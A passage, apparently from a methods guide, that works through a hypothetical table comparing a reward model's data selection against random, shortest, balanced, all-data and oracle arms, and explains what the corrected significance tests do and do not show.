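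If the model passes, three further comparisons test why, one each against the random, shortest and balanced arms. Each comparison uses a significance threshold of $0.05/3$ and has a confidence interval that extends about 4.4 points on either side of the estimate.

Suppose the results are these.

| Arm | Success (%) | Reward model's lead (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 83.5 | | |
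| Oracle (operator tier) | 82.0 | 1.5 | Not tested |
| Balanced | 81.0 | 2.5 | −1.9 to 6.9 |
| Shortest | 80.5 | 3.0 | −1.4 to 7.4 |
| All data | 79.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 to 8.0 |
| Random | 71.5 | 12.0 | 7.6 to 16.4 |

The reward model passes, so the team uses its selection for this task and this type of policy. The selection's lead over a random half shows that the scores are informative. Its lead over the shortest half is within the noise, so the team cannot claim that the model detects anything beyond speed. The team leaves out gap closed, which would be $4.5/3.0$, or 150%, because the oracle's 3-point lead over the full dataset has an interval that includes zero.
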